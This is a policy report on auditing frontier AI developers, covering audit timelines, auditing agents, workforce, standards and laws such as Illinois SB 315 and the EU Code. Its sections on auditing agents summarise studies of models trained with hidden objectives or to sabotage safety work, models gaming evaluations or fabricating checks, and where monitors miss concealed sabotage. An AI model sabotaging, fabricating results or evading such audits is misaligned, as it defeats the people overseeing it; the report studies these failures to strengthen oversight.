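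| Evidence gathering | Search and sort records | Several teams reading at once | Getting permission to see sensitive files, and waiting for a release to observe |
| Testing | Run and score most tests | Thousands of tests at once | Working out what to test for |
| Interviews | Compare answers with records | Several interviewers | Finding time with busy staff, then going back to them |
| Analysis | Flag contradictions | One analyst for each subject | Deciding what the findings mean together |
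| Company response | Check corrections against the evidence | Sending each finding when it is ready | The company's own review |
| Report | Draft text and check figures | Writing during the analysis | Sign-off and redactions |

Testing is the easiest stage to automate, but it is already fairly short. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists the dates for several OpenAI models. METR got its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and gave preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks. If testing takes three weeks of a six-month audit, automating it could save at most three weeks.

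Contracts are harder to speed up. The law firm Neal & Leroy helped METR structure and negotiate the agreements for its four-company pilot (Neal & Leroy, 2026). Faster computers wouldn't have made those talks much shorter, but a standard contract might have.

The company's response can also lead to several rounds of revision and review. After METR reviewed Anthropic's February argument about automated research, Anthropic planned changes to its report and METR wrote an updated review. METR also promised another review if the public version contained other changes that affected its opinion. Each side has to wait for the other's reply before it can finish its part.

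With more staff, auditors can assess more companies at once. METR assessed all four companies in its pilot over the same 28 days. Working in parallel increases the number of audits completed in a given time, but each one may take as long as before.

### AI systems that audit other models

Several developers now use auditing agents, which are AI agents that investigate other models. In July 2025, Anthropic published results for three such agents. In the auditing game described earlier, one of them found the hidden objective only 13% of the time, partly because it stuck to its early ideas. Running many copies and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

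Extra copies seem to have helped less than they might have. If each copy had an independent 13% chance of finding the objective, then with just five copies, at least one would find it about half the time. Probably the copies tended to make the same mistakes, or the researchers' software lost the right answer when it combined the findings.

Anthropic's other two agents did narrower tasks. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had described, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with a model at once and found seven of ten planted behaviours. It also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to review.

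In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of targets. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess it. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, investigated each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. The continuations sometimes revealed the hidden behaviour.

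Some tools lowered the agent's success rate. It fell to 22.3% with one that altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. A stronger agent would probably do better, but auditors don't know which group a real model with a hidden flaw would resemble.

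A person working with an auditing agent can catch saboteurs that the agent's own summary misses. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. Petri, an auditing agent that Anthropic developed, produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher then had two hours to judge the five models and got all of them right. The agent's own summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations for the other two, but its summary lost that evidence among thousands of milder problems.

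The researcher saved a lot of time by reading only conversations that Petri had scored as worrying. If each conversation took five minutes to read, which is an invented figure, reading all 2,100 would take 175 hours, or more than four working weeks. But this was an easy test, because the saboteurs made no attempt to hide. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that the best AI auditors probably identify more concealed sabotage than people do, but that both miss most of it.

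Automation also helps find rare behaviour. *Gram* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's system for testing whether agents sabotage their tasks. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated runs. At those rates, by the sampling formula used earlier, an auditor would need 99 to 149 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Software can complete that many runs quickly. But many of the cases came from overeagerness, so someone still has to decide which ones indicate something worse.

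### Do AI auditors share the weaknesses of what they check?

Two models trained on similar data may both accept the same bad argument. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI evaluators inherited limitations of the models they evaluated, so people needed to validate their results. A model might also judge another model from the same company too leniently.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes a study of how models solve science and mathematics problems. In one case, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. An AI auditor accepted the claim, although the number was 23² × 1,867. A human expert caught the mistake by doing the arithmetic. The auditor also raised false alarms, for instance by treating honest errors as fabrication.

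One reply is to use auditors from different companies. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), auditors from three model families examined five runs in which an agent was known to have gamed its evaluation. All three caught every case, and the researchers found no sign that auditors favoured their own family. This is encouraging, but the cheating was fairly obvious. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, where the cases were subtler, two auditors gave the same verdict 92.5% of the time, but agreement among three was only 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that all the auditors make.

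It is better to test the auditing agents on models with known flaws. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* recommends that auditors record which version of each agent they used and retest the agents periodically. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) argues for pairing an AI reader with checks that run the code. Combining them costs more but reduces false assurance. A one-line program would have exposed the false prime. However, a company that fabricates its results consistently might still fool both the AI reader and the code checks.

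These tests matter most when an agent finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and that the agent never raises a false alarm (a generous assumption). A clean result then lowers the chance of a flaw to 30% if the agent finds 58% of flaws, but only to 44% if it finds 22%. AI auditors are therefore much more useful for finding leads, which people can check, than for showing that a model is safe.

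Real assessments have the same problem. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected it had missed more. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make it harder for models to recognise that they are being tested, and a later add-on can run the tests with the model's real system prompt and surrounding software.

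Outside auditors might hesitate to rely on a tool controlled by a company they audit. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. Meridian Labs develops the current version, *Inspect Petri*, with AISI's red team, and it comes with more than 170 starting scenarios. The handover makes the tool more independent, though auditors would still need private scenarios that companies can't train on.

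### What the developer can prepare

A company can save its auditors weeks by preparing before they arrive. One way is to set up an internal audit function, a team that checks the company's own controls and reports to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to do this. In one, an employee leads the team and brings in outside specialists, so the company can keep its most sensitive material among its own staff.

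Gomez and colleagues expect checks on models to be the most expensive, go out of date fastest and disrupt releases most. Checks on governance are cheaper and last longer, so they seem a good place to start. For example, internal auditors could examine a sample of release approvals every quarter. An outside auditor could then repeat some of those checks and look more closely at anything the internal auditors had flagged, without learning the whole approval system from scratch.

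But Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal auditors independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own. An outside auditor would still have to choose some samples and look for records that the internal team never saw.

Orderly records help for the same reason. Gomez and colleagues list the records an auditor may need, including organisation charts, safety policies, incident records, test results, logs and code. If the company keeps an index that links each release to its approvals, tests and incidents, the auditor can start reading on the first day. The index might also help staff notice gaps, like the missing transcripts that Anthropic found while gathering material for METR, but it can't show that the company indexed everything.

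A standing test environment would save the auditor from arranging access for every new model. Brundage and colleagues want such environments to keep the company from watching the tests and the auditor from taking secrets. They also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. These summaries could shorten arguments about access, but the auditor would need a way to check that they left out only secrets.

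Standard contracts may be the cheapest improvement. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a baseline standard for drafting them, and OpenAI has published excerpts from the contracts it uses for pre-release tests. A company and an auditor could agree once on confidentiality, access and publication, then negotiate only the scope of each new audit.

### How much shorter could an audit be?

Suppose an audit takes 26 weeks and software speeds up a share *f* of it by a factor of *s*. The rest takes as long as before, so the new length is:

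length = 26 × ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

If *f* is 0.6 and *s* is 10, the audit takes about 12 weeks. Even with much faster software, it can't take less than 10.4 weeks, because the other 40% still takes as long as before. All these inputs are illustrative, since nobody has published a breakdown of a real six-month audit of a frontier developer. The table shows how much the result depends on them.

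| Share sped up | Twice as fast | 10 times | 100 times | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22.1 weeks | 19.0 weeks | 18.3 weeks | 18.2 weeks |
| 60% | 18.2 weeks | 12.0 weeks | 10.6 weeks | 10.4 weeks |
| 80% | 15.6 weeks | 7.3 weeks | 5.4 weeks | 5.2 weeks |

If software can speed up 60% of the audit, making that part 100 times faster instead of 10 times saves less than a week and a half. A standard contract that cut negotiations from four weeks to one would save three weeks. Once the software is reasonably fast, the company's lawyers and managers can do more to shorten the audit than its engineers can.

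An audit's usefulness could depend on those three weeks. A 12-week audit of Claude Fable 5 that began on its release day would have finished just as Fable 5.1 replaced the model. A nine-week audit would have left people three weeks, a quarter of the model's run, to use the result.

The formula leaves out the work that automation creates. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, even a successful run could leave nine wrong guesses for someone to rule out. If people needed three weeks to check everything the software flagged, the 12-week audit would take 15 weeks.

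### Who is paying for the research?

Brundage and colleagues propose that philanthropists, governments and frontier companies fund an "Auditability R&D and Pilots" portfolio, but they don't set a budget. The portfolio would fund the verification tools described earlier, independent teams that try to defeat those tools, and research on using AI to prove that software works as intended. The pilots would try AAL-3 first and AAL-4 later, and record both failures and successes.

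AVERI is one of the few organisations with a published budget for this kind of work. Kahn reported that by January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of operations. Its funders include the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer with an interest in audits. Some current and former employees of frontier companies have also donated. The full $13 million would pay for about 13 AAL-2 audits at the estimated price, but AVERI plans to spend its money mainly on research and standards.

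Public institutes have received more money, but for broader work. In 2023, the British government gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became AISI, whose work includes research, model testing and helping to build tools like Petri.

Companies also contribute in kind. METR has received model access and free tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Free tokens could make auditing agents very cheap to run, but an auditor that relies on tokens from the company it audits needs that company's goodwill to keep the agents running.

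### Why savings may go into deeper checks

Faster tools won't necessarily lead to shorter audits, because auditors may use the time they save to check more.

In the earlier sampling example, a team of five needed four days to look for a fault rate of 1%. If software made each check ten times faster, the team could finish in less than half a day, or spend the same four days on a sample ten times as large and detect a rate of 0.1%. When a single unauthorised copy of a model's weights could do great harm, the larger sample is the better choice.

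The company may prefer to finish early, and OpenAI cited automation when it defended its shorter tests in 2025. To keep an audit from ending too soon, the contract could specify how rare a fault the auditors must be able to detect. Faster tools would then shorten the audit only after the auditors had met that standard.

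## How fast can auditors and their overseers be put in place?

Even with good software, an audit needs people who can choose what to examine, question staff and take responsibility for its conclusions. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside assessments of frontier AI. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count since.

### Who the auditors are

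The estimate is based on public information about the main organisations. AISI reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees, and Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. Many of these people did research or tested models for governments, so fewer could audit a company.

The field has probably grown during 2026. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators. Anthropic's new evaluators include Accenture, a consulting firm with a huge staff, though probably few of them have tested a frontier model. In November, OpenAI announced that Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, would place assessors inside OpenAI.

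Some of the necessary skills are easy to find. Plenty of firms test corporate networks for weaknesses, and accounting firms have many people who can check records and interview managers. It is much harder to find people who can judge whether a model is hiding a skill, whether its weights are safe from government hackers, or whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team must have the same roles as the development team, because auditors can't audit a role that none of them understands. Taken literally, this seems too strong, since one experienced engineer can cover several roles and auditors can hire specialists for a few days. But someone who has never run a large training job will struggle to tell whether an odd log entry comes from a hardware fault or a hidden run. By Chiodo's standard, METR's team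 of two and a half people at Anthropic was far too small to audit the whole company.

Auditors also have to compete for these experts with the developers, which can pay them far more. The pay gap also threatens auditors' independence, because an auditor may hope to be hired by the company being audited. Many of the best candidates have worked for a developer and still own shares in it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. This rule could delay some former employees from leading audits, because they may not be able to sell shares in a private company quickly.

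The field is small enough that personal ties are hard to avoid. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended and that it takes no funding from frontier labs. Some White House officials and AI executives nevertheless consider existing evaluators too close to the companies.

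The developers have the most people with the right skills. Elon Musk suggested in September that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, and OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar in 2025. Such reviews could find real faults, but competitors have reasons to exaggerate each other's problems or to go easy on each other. Universities look like a better source of new auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest training graduate students and other academics, who often have the technical skills and could use the extra income.

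### AEF-1 and its gaps

METR, Transluce, AVERI, RAND and four other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and payment can't depend on the findings. Evaluators choose their own methods and disclose conflicts of interest, limits on their access and restrictions on what they may publish. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use the standard.

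AEF-1 helps readers judge how independent an evaluation was, but it doesn't define what makes a developer safe. Two evaluators could both comply with it and still hold companies to very different safety standards.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the checklist's tests of independence also have many loopholes. One question on the checklist is whether evaluation staff *simultaneously* work for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month can answer no, and so can someone negotiating for a job there, as one member of METR's team at Anthropic was. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

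He also objects that AEF-1 doesn't expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI, though the public announcements don't indicate that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still owns the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the assessment.

The criticism of the employment question is convincing, and the Forum could fix it by adding a few words to the checklist. AEF-1 has a general rule about disclosing conflicts, and METR disclosed the job talks, but a specific question would catch conflicts that less careful people might not disclose. A longer disclosure period wouldn't shrink the workforce, though banning everyone who had worked for a developer in the past four years might. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving such people narrow technical jobs on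 an audit that someone else leads.

Better disclosure wouldn't remove the pressure on evaluators who need access again next year. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories call for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. They also want developers to use several evaluation organisations and give them the same access as senior employees doing similar work. Some signatories run organisations that would get this work, but the demands would also make it harder for developers to influence that work.

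### What else high assurance requires

AAL-3 depends on several institutions that barely exist. The table gives their state in early December 2026.

| Institution | Purpose | State |
|---|---|---|
| Audit criteria | To define adequate safety and security | Company policies and some guidance, but no agreed standard |
| Accreditation | To show that auditors are competent | Proposals for frontier AI |
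| Oversight body | To inspect audits and punish bad auditors | Proposals |
| Independent payment | To free auditors from relying on the audited company's money | Philanthropy, with proposals for shared funds |
| Legal protection | To let auditors report bad news safely | Mainly individual contracts |

Without agreed criteria, an auditor can check whether a company followed its own policy but has little basis for calling the policy inadequate. Public bodies have started to address parts of this problem. UK AISI lists advice from Canada's institute on what evaluators should disclose, and from France's institute on what to do first when time and expertise are short. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

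Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors with a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further certificates in subjects such as biosecurity. People without a certificate could still do technical work under supervision, which would let newcomers learn on the job. The White House accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment or what independence requires, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different levels of rigour, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and would benefit from a stricter rule.

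The AICPA, the American professional body for accountants, and the AI Underwriting Company now offer an existing product, the SOC 2 examination, combined with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. This could train people who later join frontier audits, though testing a business's customer-service agent is very different from auditing the company that built the model.

Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit to oversee the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, its counterpart in US financial auditing. A government would approve its standards, but the non-profit could pay more than a government agency and so compete for experts. It might hire a second team to repeat part of an audit with the same access and see whether the results matched. Many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, to stop the industry from capturing it.

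The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a federal body that would also assign auditors to companies. This would address a weakness of accreditation, which still lets a company pick the most lenient accredited auditor. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a bill on an AI Standards and Safety Commission. The state Senate had passed the bill by 31 votes to 7 before a committee hearing on 1 July.

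An earlier version of that bill shows how easily interests can conflict. Its sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the private bodies that the bill would have empowered, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*. Another California proposal, which the committee also analysed, would make AI auditors enrol with the state from January 2027 and let people report their misconduct. Enrolment would quickly identify the auditors, but it wouldn't show whether they were any good.

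At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues list several possible sources, including insurers, business customers and a levy on the industry, and wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Insurers are attractive funders because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer cares mainly about losses it would have to cover, so a policy with a low limit gives it little reason to pay for research into catastrophes.

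Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a common fund, since philanthropy is too unpredictable to support a large field. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help set it up. A common fund is better than having developers pay auditors directly only if the companies can't decide who gets the money or withdraw their contributions after a bad report.

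Auditors also need protection from lawsuits. If an honest finding lowers a developer's share price, the developer might sue an auditor that has a tiny fraction of its wealth. Auditors could therefore reasonably refuse to audit the riskiest companies, which most need it. Brundage and colleagues favour a "safe harbour", a legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. Lawmakers would have to draft it so that someone is still liable when an audit misses a serious danger. Even without such a law, developers can promise by contract not to retaliate.

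### How long it took elsewhere

Other industries have built audit systems from a law or government plan, at very different speeds.

| System | Start | First results | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB inspections of US auditors | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, July 2002 | First inspection reports, August 2004 | 25 months |
| Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act | Law in force, November 2022 | First yearly audits due, August 2024 | 21 months |
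| US defence cybersecurity certification (CMMC) | First version, January 2020 | First official assessments, January 2025 | Nearly 5 years |

Congress created the PCAOB after the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. Its first chairman resigned within weeks of his appointment. But the law gave the SEC 270 days to confirm that the board was ready to work, and the SEC did so in April 2003. The board temporarily adopted the profession's existing standards, and a fee on listed companies gave it a steady income. It began with limited inspections of the four largest audit firms and left full inspections until 2004.

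The PCAOB could move quickly because it supervised a profession that already had standards, training and tens of thousands of staff. The same law introduced a new kind of audit, of companies' internal financial controls, which needed a new standard. The first results for large companies came in early 2005, about two and a half years after the law passed. These audits are a closer match for AI, although the auditors already knew their clients.

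The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for a yearly independent audit of how they handle risks such as illegal content. The EU named the first 19 services in April 2023, their duties began that August, and the first audits were due a year later. Choosing the services and waiting for a year of conduct to audit took up most of the 21 months between the law's entry into force and the first audit deadline. The big accounting firms did most of the work, so no new profession was needed. But the Commission adopted its detailed audit rules only in October 2023, after the first audit year had begun, and auditors and platforms had to work out much of what compliance meant themselves.

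CMMC checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive government information. It took years to set up, even though the main security standard already existed. The Pentagon launched the scheme in 2020, reduced its five levels to three in 2021 after contractors complained about the cost, and didn't finish the main rules until late 2024. Meanwhile, a new accreditation body had to approve assessment firms, which had to pass a security assessment of their own first. The Pentagon expected almost 77,000 organisations to need an outside assessment, so it couldn't rely on a handful of experts.

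If Congress passed a law on AI auditors in January 2027, an overseer built at the PCAOB's pace would publish its first inspection reports in February 2029. At CMMC's pace, the first official assessments would come in December 2031. AI's one big advantage over these examples is that only a few companies need a frontier audit. Its main disadvantage is that the standards and the profession have to develop at the same time as the overseer.

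A voluntary body could start sooner. Companies, customers and insurers could agree to accept only auditors who met its standards, and Brundage and colleagues see such pressure as a stopgap. But the body couldn't compel a reluctant developer to open its records, and a developer that disliked its inspections could leave.

### How many auditors would it take?

The number of auditors needed each year is:

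person-years = developers × auditors per developer × share of the year

If six developers each need 15 auditors for half a year, the total is 6 × 15 × 0.5 = 45 person-years. If each needs 40 auditors all year, as a standing AAL-3 audit might require, the total is 240 person-years. These inputs are illustrative, and so are the supply figures in the next table. They are based on taking "a few hundred" to mean 300 people and assuming that a third of them could work on audits.

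| Arrangement for six developers | Person-years needed | Share of all 300 people | Share of the 100 available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 auditors each for half a year | 45 | 15% | 45% |
| 9 standing auditors each | 54 | 18% | 54% |
| 40 standing auditors each | 240 | 80% | 240% |

The first arrangement looks possible with today's workforce, though it would take almost half the available people. It would also be a big increase on current practice, since 15 people working for half a year is more than ten times the effort METR put into its study at Anthropic. The third arrangement would need more than twice as many auditors as are available.

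The middle row assumes nine auditors, the number that $4 million a year would pay for at the invented rate of $2,000 a day. Forty auditors would cost almost $18 million a year for each developer, well above Brundage and colleagues' "several million". Unless software does much of the auditing, a standing audit will cost far more than they expect and the staff shortage will be severe.

The total also doesn't show which skills are scarce. If 15 of the 40 auditors at each developer came from accounting and conventional security firms, the AI specialists would still have to supply 150 person-years, when only 100 are available. Conflicts of interest would reduce the supply further. If a third of the 100 specialists had worked too recently for a developer they were meant to audit, only about 67 would remain, though some of those excluded could audit a different developer.

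Standing audits also need replacement auditors. Regular rotation would help keep auditors from growing too friendly with the company's staff, and US law already requires the lead partner on a listed company's financial audit to step aside after five years. But each new AI auditor would need time to learn the company's systems, so rotation works only if there are auditors to spare.

### Growing without lowering standards

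If the number of available auditors doubled every year, it would rise from 100 to 240 in about 15 months. But after a year of doubling, at least half would have less than a year's experience. At 50% growth a year, the same increase would take 26 months, and about a third would be that inexperienced. Newcomers can run standard tests and check records under supervision, but they are less likely than experienced auditors to recognize when a company engineer's plausible answer is wrong, or to insist on a better one.

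A law that required thorough audits before enough people could do them might produce superficial ones. Auditors short of time and skill would choose questions they could answer quickly, such as whether the company has a written policy, and companies would learn to satisfy the checklist. Brundage and colleagues warn that asking the impossible encourages corner-cutting. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* adds that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

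Established auditors have this problem too. Brundage and colleagues note that PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly found auditors taking a box-ticking approach that risks missing larger problems. More than twenty years of inspections haven't ended the practice.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective rules, while delay can leave society exposed to serious risks. Delay may also do little to increase the supply of auditors, because few people will train for a job that nobody is required to hire them for. Under the EU's voluntary code for AI developers, companies that can't find qualified outside evaluators may be excused from using them, so a shortage of auditors can reduce demand for audits.

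A gradual start seems better than waiting or demanding AAL-3 everywhere at once. An overseer could begin with a narrow audit of each leading developer, as the PCAOB began with limited inspections of four firms, and widen the scope as auditors gained experience. Brundage and colleagues also want regular public reports on the number and quality of audits the field can carry out. One of their measures is whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If auditors often disagreed about the same release decision, adding inexperienced teams wouldn't help much, and the overseer would have good reason to improve the method before requiring more audits.

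## What do laws and agreements require, and by when?

Illinois is the first US state to require frontier AI developers to hire outside auditors, but the requirement doesn't start until 2028. Six companies have made a voluntary promise to the White House to hire auditors by 31 December 2026. Neither the Illinois law nor the promise sets a date for finishing an audit.

The table compares the main laws and agreements. None of them uses the AAL scale, so the last column is a rough judgement of the lowest AAL that would satisfy each one.

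| Law or agreement | Binding? | Outside check | Key date | Level in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Yes | Yearly compliance audit | 1 January 2028 | About AAL-1 for company practices, with no model tests |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | None | In force since 1 January 2026 | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | None | 1 January 2027 | None |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary, but linked to a binding law | Outside tests of models, with exceptions | Enforcement of the law since 2 August 2026 | About AAL-1 |
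| White House accord | No | External auditor or evaluator | Hiring by 31 December 2026 | None |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | No | Standing access to the company | Under way since October 2026 | None guaranteed, but could support AAL-2 |

### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act, SB 315, in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the extra year as time for developers to build compliance programmes.

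The audit requirement applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A start-up with less revenue wouldn't need an audit, even if its model were very powerful.

The engrossed bill, the version that one chamber passed, sets out the details of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Lawmakers can still change a bill at that stage, but the law firm Cooley's summary of the signed act gives the same thresholds and audit duties, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same penalties.

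Each company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The framework must also cover models the company uses only internally and the security of unreleased weights.

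Every year, an outside auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" and describes any material deviations. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The audit covers only the section of the bill on frameworks, public reports and statements about risk. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in another section, so the auditor apparently doesn't have to check whether the company reported them all.

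The company must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, but the bill sets no deadline for the auditor. If a company hires its auditor on 1 February 2028 and the audit takes four months, the report is due around 1 July. A company that waited until December 2028 and needed a six-month audit might not publish until July 2029, if the state accepted such a late start. An auditor who started very early would have little to examine, because the company's duty to follow a framework starts on the same day as its duty to hire an auditor.

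Auditors can see everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The company may require them to read this material on its premises and forbid them from copying it or taking notes, which would protect secrets but slow the audit.

The company may pay the auditor as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. If Anthropic still owns its stake in Goodfire, for example, Goodfire couldn't audit Anthropic.

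Before publishing the report, the company can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The copies it sends to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency can contain the same redactions. Another clause implies that officials may sometimes have an unredacted copy, but nothing guarantees that they will get one.

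The penalties are small for companies of this size, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost about $1 million, so skipping a first audit might cost a company no more than commissioning one. Bad publicity would probably worry a large developer more than the penalties.

A conscientious auditor with full access to documents could approach AAL-2 on governance. But the bill doesn't require the auditor to test models, which is the main work of an AAL-1 audit. It requires "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has agreed on any for frontier AI.

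Under the engrossed bill, companies must file a disclosure statement with Illinois from 1 January 2027 or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. They can later meet an equivalent federal requirement instead of the Illinois one, but only if it includes independent audits that are about as strict. The White House accord probably wouldn't qualify, because it is voluntary.

### California and New York

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires independent audits, as Cooley notes. Both make large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. SB 53 also requires them to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model, but a company could presumably answer that none were.

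An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped that requirement before they passed the bill in September 2025. New York amended its RAISE Act after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. The amendments brought the act closer to California's law, but it still doesn't require developers to commission audits. The act will have an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which could make good use of audit reports if developers chose to commission them.

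These laws still help auditors a little. A published framework gives them specific claims to check, and a company that has to publish its risk assessments will probably keep better records.

### The EU code

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate models that pose systemic risks, but it doesn't expressly require outside evaluators. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the act. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their systemic-risk models, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched properly and found nobody qualified.

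The Code gives at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as an example of enough time for most evaluations. Some of OpenAI's testers reportedly had only a few days in 2025. The Code's figure is only an example, and it applies to testing a model, not to auditing the whole company.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to source code. The Commission can also order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU market, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times the Illinois maximum for a first violation. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August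 2025 comply.

A company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, which declined to in 2025, has to show in some other way that it complies with the act. The Commission probably couldn't fine such a company just for having no outside evaluator. For a signatory that can't use either exception, the Code requires roughly AAL-1, because outsiders test one model for a limited time. The AI Office could investigate much more deeply, but it doesn't have to.

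Vietnam's AI law, which Cooley describes, requires audits and independent tests of high-risk AI systems before release and again after significant changes. It applies to individual systems, not to frontier developers as companies, but a similar rule requiring new audits of developers after significant changes would help keep audit conclusions up to date.

### The White House accord

The US government had already set up a voluntary review of new models before the accord. Under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, officials can examine the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release (Newsday, 2026). The month is a maximum, whereas the EU Code's 20 business days are closer to a minimum. The government has kept the details of the process confidential, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the reviews are. In September, a coalition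 of advocates asked Trump to publish the details (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The accord of 29 September covers company practices as well as models. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use
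- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

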